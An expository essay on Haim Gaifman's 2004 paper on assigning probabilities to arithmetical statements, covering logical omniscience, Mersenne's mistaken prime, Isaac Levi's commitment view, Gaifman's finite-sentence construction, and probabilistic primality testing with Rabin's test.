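# Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper on assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements

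## Why standard probability leaves no room for doubt about arithmetic

*Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, a paper by the logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman (*Synthese* 140, 2004, pp. 97–119), concerns logical uncertainty, which the usual theory of probability cannot describe. Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from things one already accepts, rather than about empirical facts such as tomorrow's weather. A person has it when, for example, a mathematical claim is provable or refutable but they have found neither the proof nor the refutation. Gaifman proposes defining probabilities over a finite set of sentences, and he defends this partly by appeal to fast algorithms that test whether a number is prime and have a small chance of error.

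Gaifman, born in 1934, wrote a doctoral thesis on infinite Boolean algebras at Berkeley under Alfred Tarski. He taught mathematics and directed the programme in history and philosophy of science at the Hebrew University, and later became professor of philosophy at Columbia. The 2004 paper addresses a problem that comes partly from his own early work.

### Coherence and the primes

Start with a formal language for arithmetic, one that can express statements like "127 is prime", and let P assign a number to each sentence. Three rules make P a probability:

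- P(A) is never negative.
- P(A) = 1 if A is provable.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are provably incompatible.

"Provable" here means derivable by logic from the elementary axioms of arithmetic, which the agent takes for granted. The agent's probabilities are coherent if they obey these rules across all logical relations. Since "A or not-A" is provable and A excludes not-A, P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, and any refutable sentence gets 0. If B follows from A, then A excludes not-B, so P(A) + P(not-B) cannot exceed 1, and P(B) is therefore at least as great as P(A).

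We can check a claim that a number n is prime by dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, because any composite number has a divisor in that range. For 127, the square root is a little over 11, and it is enough to try the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The remainders are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 6, none of which is zero, so 127 is prime.

This computation can be written out as a proof. The equation 127 = 11 × 11 + 6 follows from the axioms for addition and multiplication by a long string of trivial steps. So do the equations for the other four divisions, and the fact about square roots has its own short proof. If any remainder had been zero, that division would have given a proof that 127 is not prime. The procedure works for any number, though it takes longer for larger ones.

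So for every n, either "n is prime" or its negation has a proof, and coherence requires the claim to have probability 1 or 0, even if nobody has found the proof. A person who assigns probability 0.9 to the claim that a particular 300-digit number is prime is incoherent, whether or not the number is prime. Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes, and coherence extends this idealisation to degrees of belief.

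Gaifman's own earlier theory has this consequence in an even stronger form. *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman 1964) extended probability to languages with the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Under what is now called the Gaifman condition, the probability that some number has property F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has F. In arithmetic, the simplest instances come down to sums and products, whose probabilities are already 0 or 1. The probabilities in the sequence are then either all 0 or equal to 1 from some point on, so the limit is also 0 or 1. Repeating this step for each further quantifier gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, including true sentences that cannot be proved from the standard axioms.

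Later work in the same line also leaves no room for doubt about arithmetic. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) uses a richer, higher-order logic and derives the conditions under which beliefs about finitely many sentences extend to a probability over all sentences. A belief of 0.6 in a refutable sentence cannot be extended this way, because every coherent probability assigns that sentence 0.

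The statistician Leonard Savage and the philosopher Ian Hacking both raised this difficulty in 1967, in the same volume of *Philosophy of Science*. Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory would require the person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Hacking also proposed a remedy, in which people have to follow the probability axioms only as far as the logical facts they know require.

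### Mersenne's mistake

Gaifman illustrates the problem with a belief from the seventeenth century. Marin Mersenne, a French friar and mathematician, held in 1644 that 2^67 − 1 is prime. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave its factors:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Édouard Lucas had proved in 1876 that the number is composite, by a method that yields no factors. Finding the smaller factor by trial division takes about 194 million divisions, too many to do by hand. Cole used cleverer methods and still reportedly spent three years of Sundays on it.

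A coherent Mersenne would have given the claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime probability 0, the same as 2 + 2 = 5. One standard argument for coherence is that incoherent people accept bets that lose whatever happens, and in a sense Mersenne would have done so. A ticket paying 100 livres if 2^67 − 1 is prime was worthless, and he might well have paid 90 for it. But no seller in 1644 could have known it was worthless, and nobody could have settled the bet for more than two centuries. Being willing to buy the ticket hardly seems like the kind of folly the argument is meant to expose.

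Philosophers often model belief with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true, a person's belief state is the set of worlds that the person has not ruled out, and probabilities are weights on worlds. Mersenne's belief that 2^67 − 1 is prime does not fit this model, because the number is composite at every possible world. The proposition that it is prime is therefore the empty set, as is the proposition that 2 + 2 = 5, so the model treats them as the same proposition. A person who believes the empty proposition has ruled out every world and so trivially believes every proposition, which means Mersenne would have believed that Paris is in Spain. The empty set also has weight 0, so the usual formula for probability conditional on Mersenne's claim divides by 0.

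Adding impossible worlds, in which 2^67 − 1 is prime, does not by itself make room for doubt. If such a world still obeys logic and the axioms of arithmetic, Cole's multiplication holds there too, and every other sentence follows from the resulting contradiction. If the world need not obey logic, it is just an arbitrary collection of sentences, and the model doesn't determine which other beliefs go with Mersenne's. A useful model needs something between full obedience to logic and none.

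The actual Mersenne did not believe everything. Gaifman explains that the error did not spread to the rest of his beliefs because few known deductive chains linked it to them. Finding a contradiction by multiplication meant hitting on one particular nine-digit number and multiplying it by one particular twelve-digit number. At least one short chain did exist, because Euclid had proved that whenever 2^p − 1 is prime, the number 2^(p−1) × (2^p − 1) is perfect, or equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14 is. So anyone who accepted Mersenne's claim had good reason to accept that 2^66 × (2^67 − 1) is perfect, which is false. Even with that second false belief, Mersenne could go on adding, multiplying and judging other primes as well or as badly as before. How far a mathematical mistake spreads depends on which deductions a person can carry out, and a set of possible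 worlds cannot represent that.

### The dispute with Isaac Levi

One might reply that all this is psychology, and that coherence is a standard for beliefs rather than a description of them. Isaac Levi, a philosopher in the pragmatist tradition who also taught at Columbia, worked out a view of this kind in detail, and Gaifman argues against it. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. To believe something is to take on a commitment.
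2. The commitment covers every logical consequence of what one believes, and mathematics belongs to everyone's commitments from the start.
3. Degrees of belief fall under the same rule.
4. People who fall short of their commitments have a defect, which calls for therapy.

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, explains commitment with an example. Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father, and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if the thought has not crossed his mind. Working it out later improves his performance without changing his commitments.

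Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, explains that Levi represents a person's full beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything deducible from its members. The set has a core that the person will not give up under any circumstances, and this core includes logic, set theory and mathematics. On this account, Mersenne had a standing commitment to the view that 2^67 − 1 is composite.

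Levi's conditions on probability also rule out doubt about provable arithmetical statements. If a sentence follows from a person's full beliefs, its probability must be 1. Levi lets people hold a set of probability functions instead of a single one, but every function in the set has to meet this condition.

Gaifman objects to the remaining claim, about defects. He argues that deduction is one form of inquiry among others, and that it takes time and effort as they do. Someone who sets out to factor a large number starts out unsure and works towards an answer they could not foresee, much as an astronomer does with a telescope. In Levi's system this is not inquiry in the proper sense. Inquiry, for Levi, begins with several answers that are consistent with one's full beliefs, and only one answer about 2^67 − 1 is ever consistent with them. On this view, Cole spent his Sundays getting better at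 fulfilling a commitment he already had. That seems an odd description of a mathematical discovery, though perhaps not an impossible one.

Gaifman also holds that deductive limits are constitutive of human thought. Levi lists limited computational capacity alongside failures of memory and emotional disturbance as things that keep people from fulfilling their commitments. But an angry person can reason better after calming down, whereas no rest or treatment will let anyone see the factors of a 21-digit number at a glance. "Therapy" suggests a return to a healthy state, and no thinker has ever been free of deductive limits. Machines push the limit outwards, and a laptop now factors 2^67 − 1 in a fraction of a second, but there is always a larger number. Arithmetic as a whole is harder still, since no algorithm decides, for every sentence, whether it follows from the axioms.

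Levi has a better answer to this than the talk of therapy would suggest. In *Rationality and commitment* (1997), he concedes that rational agents have no obligation to obey the principles of rationality to the letter, because they lack the memory, computing power and emotional stability. He likens beliefs to religious vows, which often create obligations that only an angel could fulfil. The *Introduction* to *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), which contains that essay, makes a further concession that bears directly on Savage's bettor. Insisting on a hundred decimal places when the situation calls for two may get in the way of acting well. The duty to recognise the implications of one's beliefs applies only "when and to the extent that the need arises". But there is no limit to how complex our problems may become, so it is always desirable to improve our capacity to deal with them.

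This weakens the objection about effort, since Levi can agree that Mersenne had no duty to spend a lifetime on long division. Levi and Gaifman start from much the same fact, that hard problems never run out. Levi sees this as a reason to keep improving, while Gaifman sees it as a reason to expect that any improved reasoner will still have limits and need some way to reason within them.

The idea of treating belief as commitment also appears outside this exchange. In *The problem of logical omniscience, the preface paradox, and doxastic commitments*, Skovgaard-Olsen uses Robert Brandom's distinction between the commitments a person acknowledges and those that follow from them, and argues that it can handle problem cases for logical omniscience without revising logic.

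Still, it is not clear what Levi should say about Mersenne. If Mersenne took on a commitment to the claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime when he asserted it, his full beliefs became inconsistent, and Levi's conditions permit no probability judgements from an inconsistent set of beliefs. As Olsson (2006) points out in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, a person in that state has no standard for telling serious possibilities from the rest, and the state is useless for inquiry and deliberation. Mersenne was plainly capable of both. Levi would presumably say that the assertion was a lapse in performance and that Mersenne remained committed to the truth, that the number is composite. This answer is consistent, but the theory then does not describe what Mersenne actually thought.

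Olsson raises a related worry, arguing that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment at least makes carrying it out more likely. His concern is whether people can decide what to believe, but the point also applies to hard computations. Everyone who accepted ordinary arithmetic was committed to 2^67 − 1 being composite, but for more than two centuries that commitment did not noticeably help bring about the belief.

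Levi acknowledges that his theory recommends a state to aim for, like the equilibrium states of thermodynamics, and doesn't describe how people psychologically reach it. But people have to hold opinions and take bets before they get there. Imagine two people in 1644, one of whom has divided 2^67 − 1 by every number up to a million and found no factor, while the other has done nothing. By Levi's standard, both should assign probability 0 to its being prime, because it is composite. Yet the divisions seem to matter. About one number in 46 of this size is prime, but among those with no prime factor below a million, slightly more than half are. Numbers of the form 2^p − 1 are not quite typical, so the right figures would differ somewhat. Still, a person who moved from long odds to roughly even ones would be responding sensibly to the work done, even though coherence allows neither figure.

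## Probabilities over a finite set of sentences

In Gaifman's proposal, each of these two people works with a finite set of sentences, and their probabilities have to respect only the logical relations they could establish using those sentences alone. The person who has tried every divisor up to a million has a larger set than the person who has tried none, so the two can assign different probabilities even though they are thinking about the same number.

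### The construction

The sentences belong to a formal language for arithmetic, in which ¬α means "not α", α ∧ β means "α and β", α ∨ β means "α or β", and α → β means "if α, then β". The set A contains the axioms of both logic and arithmetic. The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives β from α and α → β. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier sentences by modus ponens.

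So far, this is an ordinary deductive system. The restriction is that the agent may use only sentences from a finite set S in proofs. A local proof is one whose lines all belong to S. If every proof of β uses some sentence outside S, then β has no local proof, even if β itself is in S.

The function P gives a number from 0 to 1 to each sentence in S and has no values anywhere else. It has to meet four conditions, numbered (I) to (IV) in the paper. In substance they are:

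- Every axiom in S has probability 1.
- If α is in S, then so is ¬α, and P(¬α) = 1 − P(α).
- If α → β has a local proof, then P(α) ≤ P(β).
- If P(α ∧ β) = 0 and α ∨ β is in S, then P(α ∨ β) = P(α) + P(β).

Every sentence with a local proof therefore has probability 1, by induction on the lines of the proof. A line that is an axiom has probability 1 by the first condition. Any other line β comes from two earlier lines, α and α → β. The part of the proof that ends at α → β is itself a local proof, so P(α) ≤ P(β). α has probability 1 because it is an earlier line, so β does too. A sentence whose negation has a local proof has probability 0, by the condition on negations.

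Gaifman uses chains to cover cases where S contains local proofs of α → β and β → γ but not the sentence α → γ. A chain is a sequence of sentences in S in which the implication from each sentence to the next has a local proof. Here α ≤ γ means that some chain starts with α and ends with γ. Probability never falls along a chain. If chains run in both directions between α and γ, the two sentences have the same probability and count as equivalent.

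Treating equivalent sentences as a single object gives the local algebra, with "and", "or" and "not" as its operations. If S lacks some of the compound sentences, the algebra has gaps, which a stronger version of the theory fills. Sentences that are equivalent in ordinary logic can remain separate in a local algebra, which represents ignorance of their equivalence. For example, before anyone had proved that the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent, a mathematician could sensibly have been more confident of one than of the other.

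### Why a limit on proof length fails

If the agent could use any sentences but only short proofs, the limit on proof length would restrict it very little, because short proofs combine into long ones. Suppose the limit is 10 lines, and α → β and β → γ each have a proof of 6 lines. Then P(α) ≤ P(β) and P(β) ≤ P(γ), so P(α) ≤ P(γ). But a proof of α → γ may well need all 12 lines, plus a few more to connect them. The agent then has to respect an implication whose proof exceeds the limit, and a chain of a thousand such steps can lead to implications whose proofs are far longer.

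Counting only implications with proofs of at most 10 lines would not give an algebra on which to put a probability. α might then be equivalent to β, and β to γ, without α being equivalent to γ, so sentences could not be sorted consistently into groups of equivalents.

When S is finite, joining two chains in S gives another chain in S. A proof never needs to repeat a line, so a local proof never needs more lines than S has sentences. A mechanical procedure finds every sentence that has a local proof. It marks the axioms in S, then marks β whenever α and α → β are both marked, and stops when a pass through S adds no new marks.

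### A weaker and a stronger version

The four conditions allow some assignments that look clearly unreasonable. Suppose S contains α, β and α ∧ β, but not α ∨ β, and P(α ∧ β) = 0. The addition rule then does not apply, so the conditions allow P(α) = P(β) = 0.9 unless some local proof connects α with ¬β.

For instance, α might be "2^67 − 1 is prime" and β "2^67 − 1 is the product of exactly two primes". Someone with these probabilities would pay 90 livres for a ticket worth 100 if α is true, and another 90 for the same bet on β. The two tickets cost 180 livres and can return at most 100. One can see the mistake without knowing Cole's factors, because the buyer already gives no chance to both tickets winning.

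Gaifman's stronger version rules this out by defining P over the Boolean closure of S, which contains every sentence built from members of S using "not", "and" and "or". Now α ∨ β always has a probability. Here it would have to be 1.8, so no such assignment exists.

The Boolean closure is infinite because it contains repetitions such as α ∧ α and α ∧ α ∧ α, but P gives these the same probability as α. If S has n basic sentences, there are 2^n ways of making them true or false, and P amounts to a set of weights on those combinations, with weight 0 for any combination that a local proof excludes. This demands a lot of an agent with limited resources, since a full truth table for 40 sentences has about a trillion rows. The stronger version protects the agent from the pair of bad tickets, but it assumes complete mastery of one part of logic.

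### Is 91 prime?

The following example, which is not Gaifman's, shows how a probability can change as S grows. Let S contain "91 is prime", the claims that 2, 3 and 5 divide 91, the negations of all these, and the lines of arithmetic needed to compute the three remainders. Each remainder is 1, so there are local proofs that none of the three numbers divides 91. Nothing in S settles whether 91 is prime, so the conditions allow "91 is prime" to have any probability from 0 to 1, whereas coherence allows only 0.

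The agent has to get a probability from somewhere else, and one option is to count similar numbers. Of the numbers from 2 to 100, 25 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and all of those except 49, 77 and 91 are prime. This suggests a probability of 22/25, or 0.88.

Next, we add to S the sentence E, "91 is 7 times some number greater than 1", and a local proof that E implies that 91 is not prime, but not the division of 91 by 7. Three of the 25 numbers are multiples of 7 greater than 7, so by the same count we might set P(E) = 0.12. Since E rules out "91 is prime", the probability that both are true is 0.

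Finally, the agent does the division and finds that 91 = 7 × 13. The new lines go into S, and E now has a local proof. Conditionalization replaces the old probability of "91 is prime" with its probability given E:

P(91 is prime | E) = 0 / 0.12 = 0

If the division had left a remainder, the agent would have conditionalized on ¬E instead, and the answer would have been 0.88 / 0.88 = 1. That is also right, because every composite number up to 100 has a prime divisor below 10.

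The four conditions alone would have forced the value 0 on the enlarged S. Conditionalization adds a rule for adjusting every other probability that the discovery affects but does not settle.

### Hacking's and Garber's alternatives

Hacking's 1967 remedy gives a probability to every sentence but breaks the axioms in places. Gaifman's function gives probabilities only to sentences in S, where it satisfies local versions of the axioms.

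In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops Hacking's idea using "personally possible" worlds, which are the worlds a person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Suppose someone has opinions about three sentences α, β and γ, where γ is α ∨ β. A person who hasn't noticed this has eight possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and any three probabilities are acceptable. Noticing it rules out four of the worlds, so P(γ) must be at least as large as both P(α) and P(β), and no larger than P(α) + P(β). If the person also learns that α and β are incompatible, only three worlds remain, and P(γ) must equal P(α) + P(β).

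This approach also deals with the two bad tickets. Once a person has ruled out every world in which α and β are both true, P(α) + P(β) cannot exceed 1, whether or not the person has any opinion about α ∨ β. So the approach gives the right answer without closing S under "and" and "or". Pettigrew also sees no need for what the paper calls an "impoverished language" that contains all of a person's reasoning at a given time. But Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how reasoning rules out a world, while Gaifman specifies that a sentence becomes certain when it gets a local proof.

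The philosopher Daniel Garber came to logical uncertainty from a problem about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his gravitational field equations explained it. This seems to have raised Einstein's confidence in the equations. But a coherent agent gives known evidence probability 1, and conditionalizing on something with probability 1 changes no probabilities. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber 1983) argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered a logical fact, that the equations entail the anomaly.

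Garber's system starts with a language L, made up of simple sentences and their combinations. For any X and Y in L, it adds a new simple sentence "X ⊢ Y", read as "X entails Y". The enlarged language, L*, also contains all the combinations of old and new sentences. P is an ordinary probability on L*, so every tautology of L* gets 1. The new sentences have no internal structure as far as P is concerned, however, so the probability axioms do not fix their values. Garber adds one condition, called (K*), to make them behave like entailments:

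P(X ∧ Y ∧ (X ⊢ Y)) = P(X ∧ (X ⊢ Y))

In other words, the probability that X is true and entails Y while Y is false is 0. Garber proves that some probability function meets this condition and still gives every statement of the form "X entails Y" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when X is a tautology and Y a contradiction, where the value is 0.

Garber also gives a numerical example in which the evidence e has probability 1, and the hypothesis h and the entailment h ⊢ e each have probability 0.4. If the probability that both h and h ⊢ e are true is 0.3, then learning the entailment raises the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, because the entailment is more likely if h is true (0.75) than if h is false (about 0.17). Garber admits to having found no illuminating general account of when a scientist should expect this to hold.

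Garber and Gaifman both allow conditionalizing on a mathematical discovery, but they differ over what happens before it. Garber's system treats "the axioms entail that 91 is prime" as a single unit, so dividing 91 by 2, 3 and 5 has no bearing on it unless someone builds the connection into the starting probabilities. In Gaifman's system, proofs supply many of those connections. Garber's agent must also be certain of "if X, then Y" whenever this is a tautology of L, but may still doubt that X entails Y. Garber defends this by distinguishing truth from validity, and offers an extra condition for anyone who finds it strange.

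(K*) also assumes that the agent already understands what "X ⊢ Y" means. Pettigrew points out that learning its meaning involves ruling out the world in which X and X ⊢ Y are true and Y is false, and the agent may have no opinion yet about any sentence that expresses exactly this. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties, and that approaches of this kind cannot solve the problem of old evidence. Even if Howson is right, this need not count against using probabilities for arithmetic, which was Gaifman's purpose.

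Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012), in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, object to the shared strategy, which they class as changing the domain of the probability function rather than the standard of coherence. They reply that Bruno de Finetti's classic theory never required the domain to be closed under "and" and "or", so relaxing that requirement gains nothing. "91 is prime" is false in every possible state, so anyone who buys a bet on it at a positive price loses money, however few other sentences they consider. The three prefer to keep the usual standard and measure how far a person falls short of it by comparing the guaranteed loss with the size of the stakes.

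This reply is correct if the states of the world are the logically possible ones, but Hacking and Garber deny this premise. The size of the loss also doesn't distinguish a person who pays 88 livres for a ticket on "91 is prime" from one who pays 88 livres for a ticket on "2 + 2 = 5".

### Difficulties within the construction

Gaifman's agent has to give probability 1 to every sentence with a local proof, which assumes that the agent finds every such proof. If S contained everything needed to divide 2^67 − 1 by each number up to its smaller factor, the agent would have to give "2^67 − 1 is prime" probability 0, even before doing any of the roughly 194 million divisions. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, complain that some proposals just replace logical omniscience with another logical idealisation, which seems true of Gaifman's too.

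Pettigrew considers a similar worry about personally possible worlds, that a sentence might be true in all of them without the person realising it. Pettigrew's answer is that this cannot happen, because the person's own thinking ruled out the other worlds. Gaifman could give a similar answer only if S were restricted to sentences that the agent had worked through. Otherwise S can contain a local proof that nobody has noticed.

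That restriction would add something substantive to the four conditions, which don't specify how to choose S. A person who would rather not find out about 91 can leave the division by 7 out of S and keep the 0.88 indefinitely. The conditions also leave open whether S should contain what someone has proved, could prove in an hour, or could prove if they cared enough.

Negation raises a smaller technical problem. If S contains ¬α whenever it contains α, it also contains ¬¬α, ¬¬¬α and so on, so it is not finite. Treating ¬¬α as the same sentence as α solves this.

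Updating is harder to repair. Conditionalization is undefined if E has probability 0, because the formula again divides by 0. Suppose Mersenne had given probability 0 to "193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1". He could not have conditionalized on this sentence once Cole's multiplication proved it, and would have had to start again with new probabilities. An agent can avoid this by giving positive probability to every sentence that S does not refute.

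The weaker version has a further problem when S grows. Someone who assigns probability 0.9 to both α and β, and 0 to α ∧ β, cannot later add α ∨ β to S, because no value for it will satisfy the conditions. The stronger version requires anyone who assigns 0.9 to both α and β to assign at least 0.8 to α ∧ β. If they assign exactly 0.8 and then prove that α and β are incompatible, conditionalizing on that discovery lowers the probabilities of α and β to 0.5 each.

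## Probable primes, the cost of computing and evidence left unused

The four conditions constrain how probabilities fit together, but they rarely determine an actual number. Gaifman considers two sources that might supply numbers. The first is the betting odds of experts. For example, number theorists could have quoted odds on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's Claude, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Such odds reflect long experience, but two good experts may disagree widely, and nobody can check either of them by counting cases. The second source is statistical tests that use random choices. Their numbers are harder to dismiss as mere opinion because they rest on known frequencies.

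### Rabin's test

Gaifman's main example is a primality test that the computer scientist Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s from Gary Miller's earlier method. To test an odd number n, n − 1 is written as 2^s × d, with d odd, and a number b is picked at random from 1 to n − 1. The test computes the remainder when b^d is divided by n, then repeatedly squares the latest remainder and divides by n to get the next, until there are s remainders in all. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the s remainders is n − 1. If neither is true, n is composite, and b is called a witness to this.

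The test relies on two facts about primes. If n is prime, then b^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So if 1 follows any other remainder in the list, n is composite.

For 91, the list has one entry, the remainder of b^45 on division by 91, because 90 = 2 × 45. When b = 3 the remainder is 27, which is neither 1 nor 90, so 3 is a witness. Since 27² = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, 27 is an extra square root of 1, which a prime doesn't allow. This proves that 91 is composite without finding its factors, 7 and 13. When b = 10 the remainder is 90, so 10 is not a witness. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 72 are witnesses and 18 are not.

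Rabin proved that for every odd composite n, at least 3/4 of the numbers below n are witnesses. A composite number therefore has at most a 1/4 chance of passing one test, and at most a 4^−k chance of passing k independent tests. A prime always passes. Mathematicians call a number that has passed a fixed number of these tests a probable prime.

A composite number passes k tests with probability at most 4^−k. People often take this bound to be the probability that a number which has passed k tests is composite, which Gaifman points out is an error. That probability also depends on how common primes are among the numbers being tested. *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026) explains that there are roughly x/ln x primes below x, so anyone looking for a large prime can estimate how many random numbers they will need to try. Near 2^400, about one number in 277 is prime.

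If we draw 277,000 numbers of that size at random and test each once, about 1,000 will be prime, and all of these will pass. Rabin's bound allows up to 69,000 of the 276,000 composites to pass as well. A number that has passed one test might therefore have only a 1 in 70 chance of being prime, whereas the mistaken reading would give it at least a 3 in 4 chance.

The correct calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If p is the prior probability that the number is prime, then

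P(composite | k tests passed) ≤ ((1 − p)/p) × 4^−k

Gaifman assumes that p is at least 1/1000, so (1 − p)/p is at most 999, which is less than 2^10. If the number passes 10 tests, the probability that it is composite is below 2^10 × 2^−20, so the probability that it is prime is more than 1 − 2^−10. If it passes 50 tests, the probability that it is prime is more than 1 − 2^−90. The assumption is modest for numbers drawn at random, since more than one in a thousand numbers of up to about 434 digits is prime.

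Rabin's figure of 1/4 is also a worst case that few composites come near. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that if someone draws random 600-bit odd numbers until one passes a single test, the number that passes is composite with probability at most 2^−75. Their figure also depends on the random drawing.

### From "the tested number" to 2^400 − 593

So far the probability has been about "the tested number", whatever it turns out to be. Suppose it turns out to be 2^400 − 593, which Rabin reported in 1976 as the largest prime below 2^400. We would like to say that 2^400 − 593 is prime with probability above 1 − 2^−90. That requires replacing the description "the tested number" with the number's name, which is harder to justify than it seems.

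The name 2^400 − 593 determines whether the number is prime. A coherent agent who learns that this is the number being tested must move at once to probability 1 or 0, and the test results then add nothing. Gaifman's agent knows that the name settles the question but leaves that information unused, because trial division could take around 10^60 divisions. The agent still calculates with the name to run the tests, so it draws some of the name's consequences and not others, which a local algebra allows.

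The prior is the harder part of this step. A number drawn at random near 2^400 has a 1 in 277 chance of being prime, but 2^400 − 593 is odd, and about 1 in 139 odd numbers of this size is prime. Among odd numbers not divisible by 3 or 5, the proportion is about 1 in 74. As with 91, each further division changes the class and therefore the prior, and the four conditions don't determine where to stop. Also, a person who searches downwards from 2^400 for the first number to pass isn't drawing at random.

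The choice of prior makes little difference once a number has passed 50 tests, because any prior probability of primality above 2^−50 leaves the probability that the number is composite below 2^−50. The prior matters more after only ten tests. If it is one in a million, Rabin's bound guarantees only about an even chance that the number is prime.

A prior that low could be reasonable if the number came from someone with a motive to deceive. In 1995 François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime b below 307. Choosing b at random exposes such a number at least three times in four, but anyone who distrusts the source should still ask for more tests.

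### A thousand stones

Gaifman argues that we should treat these numbers as real probabilities because we already do so in a parallel case. A heap contains 1000 stones, 20 of which are of a type that someone wants. A cheap chemical test identifies them with a small chance of error. Suppose, for illustration, that every wanted stone passes and that one in a hundred of the others does too. A stone drawn at random has probability 0.02 of being the right type. Passing the test once raises this to about 0.67, and passing a second, independent test raises it to above 0.99. Nobody objects to acting on these probabilities, although the stone's composition already fixes its type and a more expensive analysis would reveal it.

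Now suppose each of the 1000 stones has a large number written on it, and the wanted stones are the 20 whose numbers are prime. Rabin's test replaces the chemical one. The proportion of wanted stones is the same, and the costs and rewards can be too. Gaifman argues that if the probabilities are a good guide to action in the first case, they are also a good guide in the second.

In both cases the person has to do some work to get the answer, either in a laboratory or by calculating, and it's hard to see why one kind of work should count and the other not. A defender of coherence might reply that the chemist lacks a fact about the first stone, while the person with the numbered stone has the decisive fact written in front of them. But the first stone is also right there on the table. The first stone could have been of another type, while no composite number could have been prime, but this difference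 doesn't change what anyone wins or loses by picking the stone.

The parity between arithmetical and chemical probabilities has limits. The argument covers only consequences that take a lot of computation to draw. If the number on a stone ends in 4, anyone can see that it is composite, and a person who still quoted 0.02 would be careless. The argument also takes its prior from the heap, where 20 stones in 1000 carry primes by stipulation. It shows that arithmetical probabilities can guide action as well as chemical ones do, but it doesn't determine the prior for a particular named number such as 2^400 − 593, which was not drawn from a heap.

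### Faster proofs of primality

The example is dated. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that determines with certainty whether any number is prime. The number of steps it takes grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. In practice people mostly use other methods, such as elliptic curve primality proving, and a laptop can prove a 121-digit number like 2^400 − 593 prime within seconds.

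Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions adds another way to settle whether a number is prime. Rubinstein reports that the proof passed a full set of machine checks. Miller's original method tries b = 2, 3, 4 and so on instead of choosing b at random, and Eric Bach showed that, if this hypothesis is true, a composite n always has a witness below 2(ln n)². For 2^400 − 593, this bound is about 154,000. Testing every b up to that figure now gives certainty, whereas 50 random choices gave only a very high probability.

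So anyone with much at stake today on whether 2^400 − 593 is prime should get the proof. But the argument requires only that good evidence take less computation than proof, and this is still true for larger numbers. In 2021 Ryan Propper and Serge Batalov found that the number written as 8,177,207 ones is a probable prime. Bach's bound would require about 700 trillion runs of the test on it, each a long computation. A lack of certainty does not seem to have held back the makers of cryptographic keys, who look for primes of a few hundred digits, and Key Material judges that the new proof changes nothing for cryptography.

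### Total evidence and its price

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a person who applies inductive logic should use all available evidence. Gaifman's agent deliberately breaks this rule. Gaifman suggests instead that people should use evidence for as long as doing so is worth the effort.

The two rules agree when evidence is free. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who maximises expected value, looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers that value. The rules can conflict when evidence costs something. Suppose Savage's bettor wins $10 for correctly naming a remote digit of π. A guess is worth $1 on average, so calculating the digit is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9. This reasoning is sensible, but it gives each possible digit probability 1/10. Coherence forbids that, so the standard theory can't be used to decide whether the calculation is worth doing.

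Rabin's test allows a finer version of the same calculation. Suppose that using a composite number by mistake would cost $1 million, that each test costs one cent, and that the prior probability of the number being prime is 1/277. After 17 passed tests, the expected loss from a mistake is at most about 1.6 cents. An 18th test would cut that by three quarters, saving about 1.2 cents, which is more than the test costs. A 19th would save only about 0.3 cents, so on these figures it is best to stop at 18.

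Savage suspected, but could not show, that a theory which allowed for the cost of thinking would end in paradox. Working out whether a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation that takes effort, and so is working out whether that second calculation is worth doing. The person with the cent-a-test budget, for example, did not count the effort spent on the sum above.

Gaifman responds to the regress by giving up the idea of a single calculation that covers everything, including itself. A person chooses a finite S by rough judgement, under whatever deadline applies, and calculates within it. If the result looks doubtful, they can enlarge S and start again. The regress ends wherever the person stops. A crude estimate is usually good enough, because running slightly too many or too few tests does little harm. However, the theory does not cover the judgement used to choose S.

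What people ordinarily believe also depends on what they take for granted. Gaifman compares a seminar with a lottery. People plan on the belief that next week's seminar will take place, although illness or a burst pipe might prevent it. Many of them would not flatly say that a lottery ticket will lose, although that is far more likely than the seminar taking place. People think about the odds when they consider a lottery, but they assume the usual conditions when they plan a seminar. If someone mentions a flu outbreak, they start thinking about the odds for the seminar too.

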